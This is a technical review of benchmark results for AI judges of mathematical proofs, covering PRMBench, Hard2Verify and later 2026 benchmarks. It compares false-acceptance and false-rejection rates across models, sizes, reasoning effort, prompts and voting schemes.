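Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tried to make a PRM less lenient. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, to give the right one the higher score. Some wrong steps came from later in the same solution. Such a step may be true, but it is wrong as the next step because the solution hasn't yet established it. They call the result PRISM.

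| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.6% | 65.5 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% | 50.5 |

Agrawal and colleagues describe the rise in false rejections as marginal compared with the fall in false acceptances. The rise is smaller in percentages, but there are many more correct steps than flawed ones. On a typical PRMBench item, PRISM would catch about half a flawed step more than the original model but wrongly flag almost one more correct step, so it would make more mistakes in total despite its higher PRMScore. PRISM also had the better trade-off between the two error rates when the researchers varied the threshold, so a stricter threshold doesn't fully explain the gain. However, its training pairs came from PRM800K, so it may have learned from some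 of the solutions that GPT-4o altered for the benchmark.

GenPRM-7B's rejection of nearly half of the correct steps in PRMBench is hard to reconcile with its performance elsewhere. It accepts 86.6% of correct solutions on ProcessBench's MATH subset, which would be impossible if it rejected correct steps at that rate there. Flagging every correct step after the first fault would explain a false-rejection rate of only about 40% on PRMBench. Part of the difference probably comes from the prompt or from how the researchers read the model's output, so its 26.1% false-acceptance rate should not be taken as evidence that it is unusually good at finding errors.

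PRMBench covers only written reasoning, and Song and colleagues named problems that combine text and images as a direction for future work.

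## Checking proofs by frontier models in Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test how well a judge can check work by the strongest models, whose mistakes may be harder to see. PRMBench and ProcessBench don't measure how well judges do on such work.

### How the researchers built it

Of the benchmark's 80 problems, 39 come from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 12 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and the rest from other olympiads. All became public between July 2024 and July 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code. The researchers dropped garbled solutions and those with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 of the 240. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended problems, so a judge can't grade them just by comparing the final answer with a known one.

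Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Jury* that solutions in Hard2Verify average about 2,000 tokens (word fragments), 2.7 times the length of the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. The number of steps is similar, so each step contains more than twice as much text for a judge to check before giving a verdict on it.

The labeling involved 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of labeling and three rounds of review. Labeling took an average of 90 minutes per solution and review took 63, for a total of 510 hours across 200 solutions. Annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, or 42%.

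The labeling rules are strict. If a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotators had to confirm that the argument carries over. If a proof leaves out a case, no single step contains the omission, so they marked the last step wrong. This makes the location of some errors somewhat arbitrary. A judge that rejects the step where the proof splits into cases and accepts the last step may have found the real fault, but it is scored as making one false rejection and one false acceptance.

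Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are correct throughout, although more than half of its steps are correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together wrote 128 solutions, of which 38 are correct, with GPT-5 doing better than Gemini. The three models rank in the same order in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, which looked for flawed reasoning behind right answers to 32 questions. It found flaws behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini's 27 and 11 of Claude's 26. These shares are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose questions that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning.

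### Error rates for steps and whole solutions

The critic models' rates below come from the prompt that asks for a verdict on every step.

| Judge | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 4.9% | 24.1% | 9.5% |
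| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.9% | 10.5% | 22.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 79.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-5 misses 166 wrong steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro misses 167, but Gemini rejects twice as many correct steps. Among the other critics in the table, false-acceptance rates vary widely, while false-rejection rates stay between 1.6% and 5.5%.

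The weakest critics accept nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct flagged only 96 of the 1,860 steps, and 79 of those (82%) were wrong. GPT-5 flagged 675 steps, and 91% of them were wrong. Llama's main weakness is that it flags too few steps. It misjudged 718 steps in total, compared with 780 for a judge that accepted every step.

Pandit and colleagues ranked all 23 critics by balanced F1 and found the same pattern. Toward the bottom of the ranking, accuracy on wrong steps falls close to zero, while accuracy on correct steps approaches 100%. The ranking also roughly follows the critics' ability to solve hard problems, so the researchers suggest that critics may need a certain level of that ability.

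Some of the 29 judges don't fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejects 15.6% of correct steps and 13.2% of wrong ones, which is slightly worse than guessing. Skywork-PRM-7B does much worse, rejecting 48.5% of correct steps and 25.5% of wrong ones. This might be because it gives low scores to opening steps, which are usually correct since most solutions go wrong only after a few steps.

Some judges that did well on ProcessBench do badly on Hard2Verify. Llama's balanced F1 for locating the first error falls from 58.0 to 2.5. When asked directly for the first wrong step, it named the right one in 2 of 158 flawed solutions. Compared with ProcessBench, Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions from stronger models, longer steps and stricter labels. The results don't show how much each difference contributes to the drop.

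### How one error becomes five

Hard2Verify contains 780 wrong steps, an average of 4.9 per flawed solution. Some are wrong only because they build on earlier errors, since the benchmark doesn't allow "error carried forward".

A judge that flagged only the first wrong step in every flawed solution would get a perfect score for locating first errors and for judging whole solutions. But it would catch only 158 of the 780 wrong steps, for a false-acceptance rate of 79.7%. Its balanced F1 for steps would be 33.7, lower than the 35.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which locates the first error in only 28% of flawed solutions.

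The prompt for critic models explains the rule, so a critic that stops after the first error is not following instructions. PRMs don't get such a prompt. In the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, flawed solutions contain 4.8 wrong steps on average. The PRM flags at least one step in 78% of these solutions but only 22% of the wrong steps. Part of its 77.9% false-acceptance rate may therefore come from treating later steps differently rather than from missing errors.

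For critics, a rough calculation can estimate how many of the missed steps were in solutions they accepted outright. GPT-5 missed 166 wrong steps and accepted 10 flawed solutions outright. If those solutions had the average number of wrong steps, they would account for about 49 of the missed steps, and the other 117 or so would be in solutions where GPT-5 objected to something else. The same calculation attributes about 320 of Claude Sonnet 4's 439 missed steps, and about 650 of Llama's 701, to solutions they accepted outright. The weaker judges' high rates therefore come mostly from failing to notice anything wrong in a solution, while GPT-5's comes mostly from listing the wrong steps incompletely.

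The rule can also inflate the false-rejection rate. If a judge wrongly objects to step 3 of a correct proof, the rule requires it to reject every later step that uses step 3, so one misjudgment can add five or six false rejections.

### A missing case that a judge accepted

Pandit and colleagues looked closely at the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance that accepts 63.5% of wrong steps. They found that it often accepts claims that the solution has only partly justified. One example comes from problem A1 on the 2024 IMO shortlist, which asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

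⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. Here ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers.

To see what went wrong, write α as m + β, where m is a whole number and β is at least 0 and less than 1. Small values of n already rule out most possibilities:

- For n = 2, the sum is 3m + ⌊2β⌋, which must be even. Either m is even and β is below 1/2, or m is odd and β is at least 1/2.
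- For n = 3, the sum is 6m + ⌊2β⌋ + ⌊3β⌋, which must be a multiple of 3. Now either m is even and β is below 1/3, or m is odd and β is at least 2/3.

A complete proof has to deal with both remaining cases. Claude Sonnet 4's solution stated that if α is not an even integer, then m is odd and β is at least 2/3. This left out the numbers with m even and β between 0 and 1/3, such as α = 0.2. For α = 0.2, the sum is 0 for every n up to 4, so the number passes the first four tests, but it fails at n = 5, where the sum is 1. The solution's final answer is right, but the proof doesn't show why numbers like 0.2 fail.

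The annotators marked the step wrong because of the missing case. They also objected that it used Weyl's equidistribution theorem without giving the estimate or the choice of n that the argument needed. The theorem describes how the multiples of an irrational number spread out between whole numbers. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, although trying α = 0.2 would have exposed the gap.

In the paper's other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single input and then treated it as true for all inputs. Pandit and colleagues don't report how many of the model's false acceptances are of this kind.

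### How detection depends on who wrote the proof

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged solutions. All three caught the largest share of wrong steps in Claude's solutions, while GPT-5 and Gemini did worst on Gemini's. Claude rarely found errors in solutions by the other two, which are stronger models. Zhou and colleagues cite other work in which weaker models were also too lenient when judging solutions by stronger ones.

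The false-rejection rate also depended on which model wrote the solution. Gemini rejected 7.1% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 14.9% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed the most errors in its own solutions, so it was more lenient toward its own work on both measures. GPT-5's false-rejection rate varied less with which model wrote the solution.

Claude's errors may be more obvious, as Pandit and colleagues conclude, but the rule about dependent steps could also contribute. If Claude's mistakes tend to invalidate more of the later steps, a judge that notices one mistake can correctly flag all of those steps. The paper doesn't report the share of first errors each judge caught according to which model wrote the proof, which would help to separate the two explanations.

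Pandit and colleagues also compare solving with checking. For each problem, they calculate the share of a model's own steps that are correct and the share of those steps that it judges correctly. The second share is usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because the two shares are equal for a judge that accepts every step. To score higher at checking, a model only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Even Claude Sonnet 4 does that easily, flagging 341 wrong steps and 27 correct ones across the proofs written by all the models.

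### What 42 correct solutions can show

GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 correct solutions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 28% for its false-rejection rate (Wilson method). The interval for its false-acceptance rate is narrower, at 3% to 11%, because there are more flawed solutions (158).

The sample is too small to confirm even a large difference in false rejection. GPT-5 rejected six correct solutions and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one. The evidence for a difference is strongest if GPT-5 also rejected the solution that Claude rejected, which leaves five that only GPT-5 rejected. Even then, if the two judges were equally strict, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 16.

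The PRM results cover only half the benchmark. Most of the PRMs' percentages fit a set of 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions, with 505 correct and 393 wrong steps in total. The researchers set the thresholds on 100 randomly selected solutions, but they don't say whether the published rates come from those 100 or from the rest. If they come from those 100, the PRMs' scores are probably somewhat too high.

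The percentages reported for Skywork's two PRMs are consistent with only 17 correct and 73 flawed solutions, so another ten are missing without explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rejected 8 of 18 correct solutions, which gives an interval of about 25% to 66% for the rate at which it rejects correct solutions.

The rates for steps are based on 1,860 labels, but they are less precise than they would be with that many independent labels, because a judge that misses one error often also accepts the steps that rest on it. Wang, Singh and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole solutions. Their 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's balanced F1 is plus or minus 3.7 points, about one and a half times as wide as it would be if the steps were independent.

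### Results for models released in 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify in August 2026. Their figures for recall on wrong steps and balanced accuracy together give both error rates:

| Judge | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 10.1% | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 11.0% | 71.2 |
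| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.5% | 9.7% | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 7.5% | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4% | 6.4% | 66.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.7% | 6.5% | 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.6% | 4.0% | 53.8 |

The 2026 figures can be used to compare the models in this table with each other, but not with those from 2025, because the two tests used different prompts. Wang, Singh and colleagues asked for a list of specific defects and counted every step not on the list as accepted. The open model gpt-oss-120b took both tests, and its false-acceptance rate was 38.3% in the first and 49.7% in the second. The change of prompt may also explain why Gemini seems to have become much worse at checking proofs since version 2.5 Pro, which accepted only 21.4% of wrong steps.

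When both models used the original prompt, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 85.3 and GPT-5 had 85.8. There is no sign of progress between the two versions, although chance could hide a difference of two or three points.

Larger improvements came from combining several runs. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b three times on each solution:

| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
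|---|---|---|
| Each run alone | 45–48% | 6–7% |
| Majority vote | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Reject a step if any run flags it | 25.9% | 12.7% |
| Discussion between the runs | 21.4% | 13.6% |

The runs often flag different steps, so a majority vote discards many valid objections. Keeping every objection nearly halves false acceptance and about doubles false rejection. In the last method, the three runs exchange arguments about their findings before another instance of the model writes a joint verdict.

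In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) pooled eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini in the same way and caught about 90% of Hard2Verify's wrong steps. They also had the model rewrite each proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check the modules one at a time. This caught about as many wrong steps as direct judging, with 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

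### Newer proof benchmarks

Several 2026 benchmarks extend the test to other kinds of proof. The newest judges they include are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the results don't cover models released in autumn 2026.

VerifierBench, part of *AdvancedMathBench*, is the largest set with both error rates. It has 888 expert-labeled proofs by language models, at undergraduate and doctoral level. Unlike Hard2Verify, it separates fatal errors from recoverable ones such as slips in notation. Judges must decide whether each proof is valid and explain why. Another model then compares their explanations with the experts' analysis. The last column below is the share of flawed proofs that the judge rejected with an explanation that did not match the experts' analysis.

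| Judge, on VerifierBench | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepts most flawed proofs, but when it rejects one, its reason is nearly always sound. GPT-5.5 rejects about twice as many flawed proofs, but gives a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of them.

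GPT-5.5's false-positive rate on VerifierBench (26.7%) is higher than GPT-5's on whole solutions in Hard2Verify (6.3%), but a typical flawed solution in Hard2Verify has several wrong steps, which makes it easier to reject. VerifierBench uses proofs on which repeated checks by another model disagreed, so its rates describe unusually difficult cases.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built two test sets for locating the first error in a proof, one of 350 olympiad problems and one of 200 university problems. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer for 72.3% of the olympiad proofs and 75.0% of the university ones. These figures combine correct and flawed proofs, so they don't give the false-positive or false-negative rate. Adding computer-checked evidence in Lean for individual steps raised the scores to 81.4% and 84.5%.

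Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 research mathematics papers containing 109 known errors that their authors had later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors, even with eight runs pooled. A second set has 16 proofs by AI systems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5, reading each proof directly, found 54% of these errors in a single run, and 76% of its objections matched an error from the referees' reports. Checking the proofs module by module raised the share of errors found to 66%. Only three of the 16 proofs are correct, which is too few to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would reject a correct proof.

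Judges can also disagree widely about the same proofs. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from research papers, a proof passed only if the judge accepted every step. GPT-5 accepted 3% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs and 2% of Claude Opus 4.5's, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted at least 17% of each model's proofs, including its own. Without expert labels for the steps, these figures can't show whether GPT-5 was too strict or Claude too lenient.

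Expert labels don't always settle such disputes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if three judging runs all accepted it. The verdicts differed from a human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs, with 45 false acceptances and 76 false rejections. The researchers gave 40 of the disputed proofs to GPT-5.5 without showing it either verdict, and it agreed with the judges on 45% of them. Many of the false acceptances came from the grading scale. The human grader had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could only choose 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass.

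## How error rates change with model size and reasoning effort

Judges from different developers differ in training data and release date as well as size, so comparing a small Llama model with a large Qwen model can't isolate the effect of size. Comparisons within one model family isolate it better, because developers usually train all the sizes on similar data at about the same time.

### Larger critics on ProcessBench

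Zheng and colleagues tested several model families in more than one size. The rates below are for the OlympiadBench subset, using a vote over eight answers. "7B" means 7 billion parameters, and the last column combines false acceptances with mislocations.

| Family | Size | Correct solutions rejected | First error not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B | 66.1% | 73.5% |
| | 14B | 21.2% | 68.5% |
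| | 32B | 4.1% | 74.7% |
| | 72B | 7.4% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | 8B | 98.5% | 67.6% |
| | 70B | 30.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 7B | 8.3% | 92.3% |
| | 72B | 2.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 14B | 5.9% | 79.3% |
| | 32B | 8.8% | 66.6% |

In Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of general chat models, the false-rejection rate falls by at least 50 percentage points between 7B and 32B on all four subsets, while error accuracy changes by less than 9 points. Error accuracy then rises by 10 to 14 points between 32B and 72B. On OlympiadBench, the 72B model correctly identifies the first error in about 89 more of the 661 flawed solutions than the 32B model, but it also rejects about 11 more of the 339 correct ones.

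In Llama-3.1 too, the 70B model rejects far fewer correct solutions than the 8B model, but it is only slightly better at identifying the first error on OlympiadBench and slightly worse on MATH and Omni-MATH.

Although the last column is nearly constant, the kind of failure probably changes with model size. The 7B Qwen model accepts 33.9% of correct solutions. If it accepts flawed solutions no more often than that, it must mislocate the error or give an unreadable answer for at least 40% of flawed solutions. The 32B model accepts nearly all correct solutions, and many of its failures are probably false acceptances. The larger model may therefore be more likely to pass a flawed solution, even though its error accuracy is almost the same.

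Balanced F1 generally rises with model size within a family, which supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that larger models identify errors better. However, the 32B Qwen model has lower error accuracy than the 14B one on all four subsets.

Even the small Qwen2.5 models trained for mathematics or coding make few false rejections, so larger ones improve mostly in error accuracy.

The prompt also affects the error rates of the small model that larger ones are compared with. With the *DeepCritic* prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already lenient on OlympiadBench, and its F1 implies that it located only about 16% of first errors. A larger model given that prompt could improve mainly by finding more errors.

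### Larger critics on Hard2Verify

The results on Hard2Verify, where critics label every step, look quite different:

| Family | Size | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B | 86.8% | 15.6% |
| | 14B | 67.4% | 11.7% |
| | 72B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 62.4% | 7.0% |
| | 14B | 63.2% | 5.8% |
| | 32B | 64.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3, mixture of experts | 30B | 54.2% | 4.4% |
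| | 235B | 52.3% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 42.7% | 6.9% |
| | 120B | 38.3% | 5.5% |

The three standard Qwen3 models detect between 36% and 38% of wrong steps, so quadrupling the size brings no improvement. The two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, about 3 billion parameters in the 30B model and 22 billion in the 235B model. The 235B model detects only two percentage points more of the wrong steps than the 30B model. The larger gpt-oss model has six times as many parameters as the smaller one and detects about four points more.

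Qwen2.5-72B is mostly just more lenient than the 14B model. It rejects fewer correct steps, as it also does on ProcessBench, but accepts many more wrong ones.

GPT-5 accepts 21.3% of wrong steps and GPT-5-mini accepts 32.7%, while both reject between 5% and 6% of correct ones. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes or said how their training differed, so size alone may not explain the gap.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that accuracy among newer models did not clearly rise in proportion to their size. But with each of three prompts, smaller open models accepted flawed proofs (which the paper calls "false negatives") substantially more often than frontier models did. Since the gap in balanced accuracy was fairly small, the smaller models must have offset much of this difference by rejecting fewer correct proofs. A developer who looked only at balanced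 accuracy might replace a frontier model with a cheaper one and let more flawed proofs through.

### Larger process reward models

PRMs show no consistent effect of size either:

| PRM pair | Benchmark | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B to 72B | PRMBench | 69.4% to 61.3% | 4.6% to 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B to 72B | Hard2Verify | 72.0% to 77.9% | 12.9% to 10.5% |
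| ReasonEval, 7B to 34B | PRMBench | 78.8% to 51.6% | 4.5% to 20.9% |
| Skywork-PRM, 1.5B to 7B | Hard2Verify | 92.9% to 74.5% | 25.5% to 48.5% |

On PRMBench, the larger Qwen PRM catches more wrong steps than the 7B version but also rejects slightly more correct ones. It also identifies more first errors on every ProcessBench subset. On Hard2Verify, it catches 87 of 393 wrong steps, compared with 110 for the 7B version, but identifies the first error in 23 flawed solutions, compared with 21. The larger model may treat later steps differently once a solution has gone wrong. Another possible reason is that Pandit and colleagues set a separate threshold for each PRM, which could make the larger one more lenient regardless of its ability.

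Both error rates are needed because models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in strictness. In the results of Song and colleagues, ReasonEval's PRMScore is 60.1 at 7B and 60.5 at 34B, but on a typical PRMBench item the larger model would catch about 0.6 more wrong steps and reject almost two more correct ones.

The larger Skywork PRM is also stricter, but both sizes flag correct steps more often than wrong ones, so extra strictness is no improvement.

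### Strict on one benchmark, lenient on another

The ProcessBench results suggest that small judges reject too many steps, while Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges on Hard2Verify accept nearly every step. Part of this conflict comes from treating "weak" and "small" as the same thing. The judges that accept the most wrong steps on Hard2Verify include Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, none of which is likely to be small. The smallest critic in the test, Qwen2.5-7B, rejects a larger share of correct steps than any of the other 22 critics. It also accepts most wrong steps, because it barely distinguishes them from correct ones.

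The question put to the judge explains more of the difference. On Hard2Verify, 19 of the 23 critics rejected more of the 42 correct solutions when asked for the first error, as in ProcessBench, than when asked to label every step:

| Share of correct Hard2Verify solutions rejected | Labels every step | Names the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3% | 23.8% |
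| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11.9% | 21.4% |

With the first-error prompt, Qwen3 behaves much as Qwen2.5 did on ProcessBench. Its false-rejection rate falls with size, from 31.0% to 11.9%, but its error accuracy doesn't improve (22.8% at 8B and 15.8% at 32B). With the step-by-step prompt, the false-rejection rate doesn't fall with size. The wording of the first-error prompt may partly explain this difference. It defines the judge's task as identifying the first incorrect step, which suggests that there is one, and larger models may be better at following the later instruction to answer −1 if every step is correct.

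These percentages are based on 42 solutions, so the 8B and 32B Qwen3 models differ by only eight rejections. Qwen2.5-72B is also a clear exception. It rejected 57.1% of correct solutions with the first-error prompt on Hard2Verify but only 7.4% on OlympiadBench, where the task was much the same. Some of its Hard2Verify answers may have been unreadable, or it may have misjudged the harder proofs.

Error rates depend on training as well as on the prompt. At 7B, the general and mathematical Qwen2.5 models have very different error rates when given the same ProcessBench prompt and the same solutions.

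Most of the small critics on Hard2Verify also belong to a newer generation. Qwen3-8B accepts fewer wrong steps than Qwen2.5-7B and rejects fewer correct ones. It also catches more than twice as many wrong steps as the larger Qwen2.5-72B. But Pandit and colleagues ran every Qwen3 model in "thinking" mode, which makes it reason at length before answering, and the Qwen2.5 models have no such mode. The improvement could come from the newer training, the longer reasoning or both.

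Problem difficulty doesn't explain well why small judges are strict on ProcessBench, since Qwen2.5-7B rejects 66.8% of correct grade-school solutions, about the same as on OlympiadBench. It also doesn't explain the leniency on Hard2Verify well, because harder problems on ProcessBench generally led to more false rejections. A more plausible cause of the leniency is that stronger models wrote the Hard2Verify solutions, and their mistakes tend to be harder to see.

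Neither team ran the experiment needed to separate these explanations, which is to test the same models with both prompts on both benchmarks, with thinking switched on and off.

In newer tests, weak judges are sometimes too strict. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models checked logic proofs, and false rejection was the most common error at every level of ability. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, each time for an error that wasn't there. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, still rejected 12%.

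### More reasoning per answer

Some models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before they answer. Pandit and colleagues ran three of them at low, medium and high effort on the step-labeling task. They report only balanced F1 for the lower settings, but it is possible to estimate the false-acceptance rate from it. If T is the share of correct steps accepted and F is balanced F1, the share of wrong steps caught is:

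F × T ÷ (2T − F)

At their highest settings, all 23 critics accepted at least 84% of correct steps. Assuming the same at low effort gives these ranges:

| Judge | Balanced F1, low effort | Balanced F1, high effort | Wrong steps accepted, low effort (estimate) | Wrong steps accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 | 54–57% | 42.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 74.6 | 52–56% | 38.3% |
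| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.8 | 30–38% | 21.3% |

Higher reasoning effort seems to prevent between a fifth and nearly half of false acceptances, depending on the model. At high effort, the three models reject between 5% and 7% of correct steps. Without the low-effort figures, we can't tell whether longer reasoning made them reject correct steps slightly more often or less often.

For gpt-oss, reasoning effort affects scores much more than model size does. At low effort, the 120B model scores less than two points above the 20B model, while moving from low to high effort adds 11 to 13 points. The 20B model at high effort therefore scores well above the 120B model at low effort. This comparison doesn't account for cost, and a small model that reasons for much longer may not be cheaper to run.

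*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that longer reasoning also made every model's verdicts more consistent across repeated runs. Even the least consistent frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, was about 7.6% ahead of the most consistent open model, Qwen3.5-122B. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. One prompt in the test made models more likely to reject correct proofs and lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%.

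### Voting over several answers

Another way to spend more computation is to ask the judge several times and take the most common answer. Zheng and colleagues tested open models with a single answer and with a vote over eight:

| Judge, on OlympiadBench | Correct solutions rejected: one answer, vote | First error not named: one answer, vote |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 68.1%, 45.4% | 62.2%, 38.6% |
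| Meta-Llama-3-70B | 58.4%, 8.0% | 79.1%, 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.6%, 30.1% | 67.2%, 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.5%, 7.4% | 66.3%, 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0%, 66.1% | 74.6%, 73.5% |

QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, gains the most from voting. Its average balanced F1 over the four subsets rises from 49.1 to 71.5. The gain may come mostly from ignoring unreadable answers rather than from better judgment. If about 40% of the model's single OlympiadBench answers were unreadable, perhaps because it never finished reasoning, and the vote ignored them, both of its accuracies would rise by about as much as they did. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable, so this is a guess.

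Voting across runs tends to make a judge more lenient, because runs that accept a solution all give the same answer, "no error", while runs that reject it may name different steps. If three of eight runs accept a solution and the other five each name a different step, the solution passes. This would explain why Meta-Llama-3-70B rejects far fewer correct solutions after a vote but also finds fewer errors.

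Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, rejected more correct solutions after voting. The increase was largest on GSM8K, where its false-rejection rate rose from 33.7% to 66.8%. The likely reason is that the single answer always used the most probable next word, while the eight answers used in voting involved random choices, which may cause more errors in a small model. With single answers, Qwen2.5-32B also rejected fewer correct solutions than the 7B model, though the gap was smaller than with voting. On OlympiadBench, the false-rejection rate fell from 54.0% at 7B to 10.0% at 32B.

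On Hard2Verify, majority voting barely improved gpt-oss-20B's low-effort score, which stayed well below its high-effort score. Pandit and colleagues collected 32 low-effort answers per solution, drew between 4 and 16 of them at random, and took a majority vote on each step. They repeated this ten times for each number of answers. They suggest that checking is sequential, so one high-effort answer is more useful than many low-effort ones.

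Majority voting may also fail to help because it makes a judge more reliable on the errors it usually catches and worse on the ones it usually misses, so the two effects can cancel out. If each run has a 40% chance of flagging a certain wrong step, a majority of nine runs will flag it only about 27% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority will flag it about 73% of the time. This fits the result of Wang, Singh and colleagues, who found that majority voting didn't help gpt-oss-120B either.

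The gains for QwQ don't contradict the lack of gains for gpt-oss-20B, because the experiments differed. The QwQ experiment changed how the model generated its answers and used voting to choose one step number per solution. The gpt-oss experiment used a separate vote for each step and compared the result with an ordinary sampled answer.

Repeating a question also can't remove an error that a judge makes every time. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 with a direct prompt failed on both valid and invalid proofs across repeated trials, and its verdicts varied only slightly. A stricter procedure that checks one step at a time gave the same verdict in every run and accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It rejected one of the others because it read a condition literally, whereas the human expert had assumed that certain matrix entries could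 not be zero. More runs would presumably have repeated that objection.

### Does solving ability predict checking ability?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of how well models solve problems and how well they judge solutions. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters in both roles. The mathematical part had 2,347 problems. Each model tried every problem 64 times, and the study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. The models then judged whole solutions, and their main score was balanced accuracy.

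Overall, models that solved more problems were also better judges, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It changed with difficulty, though:

- On hard problems, which models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy leveled off at around 65%, and better solvers were hardly better judges.
- On medium problems, solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, the correlation was above 0.9.
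- On the easiest problems, many models solved nearly everything but still differed as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had success rates close to 100%, yet their balanced accuracies were about 10 points apart.

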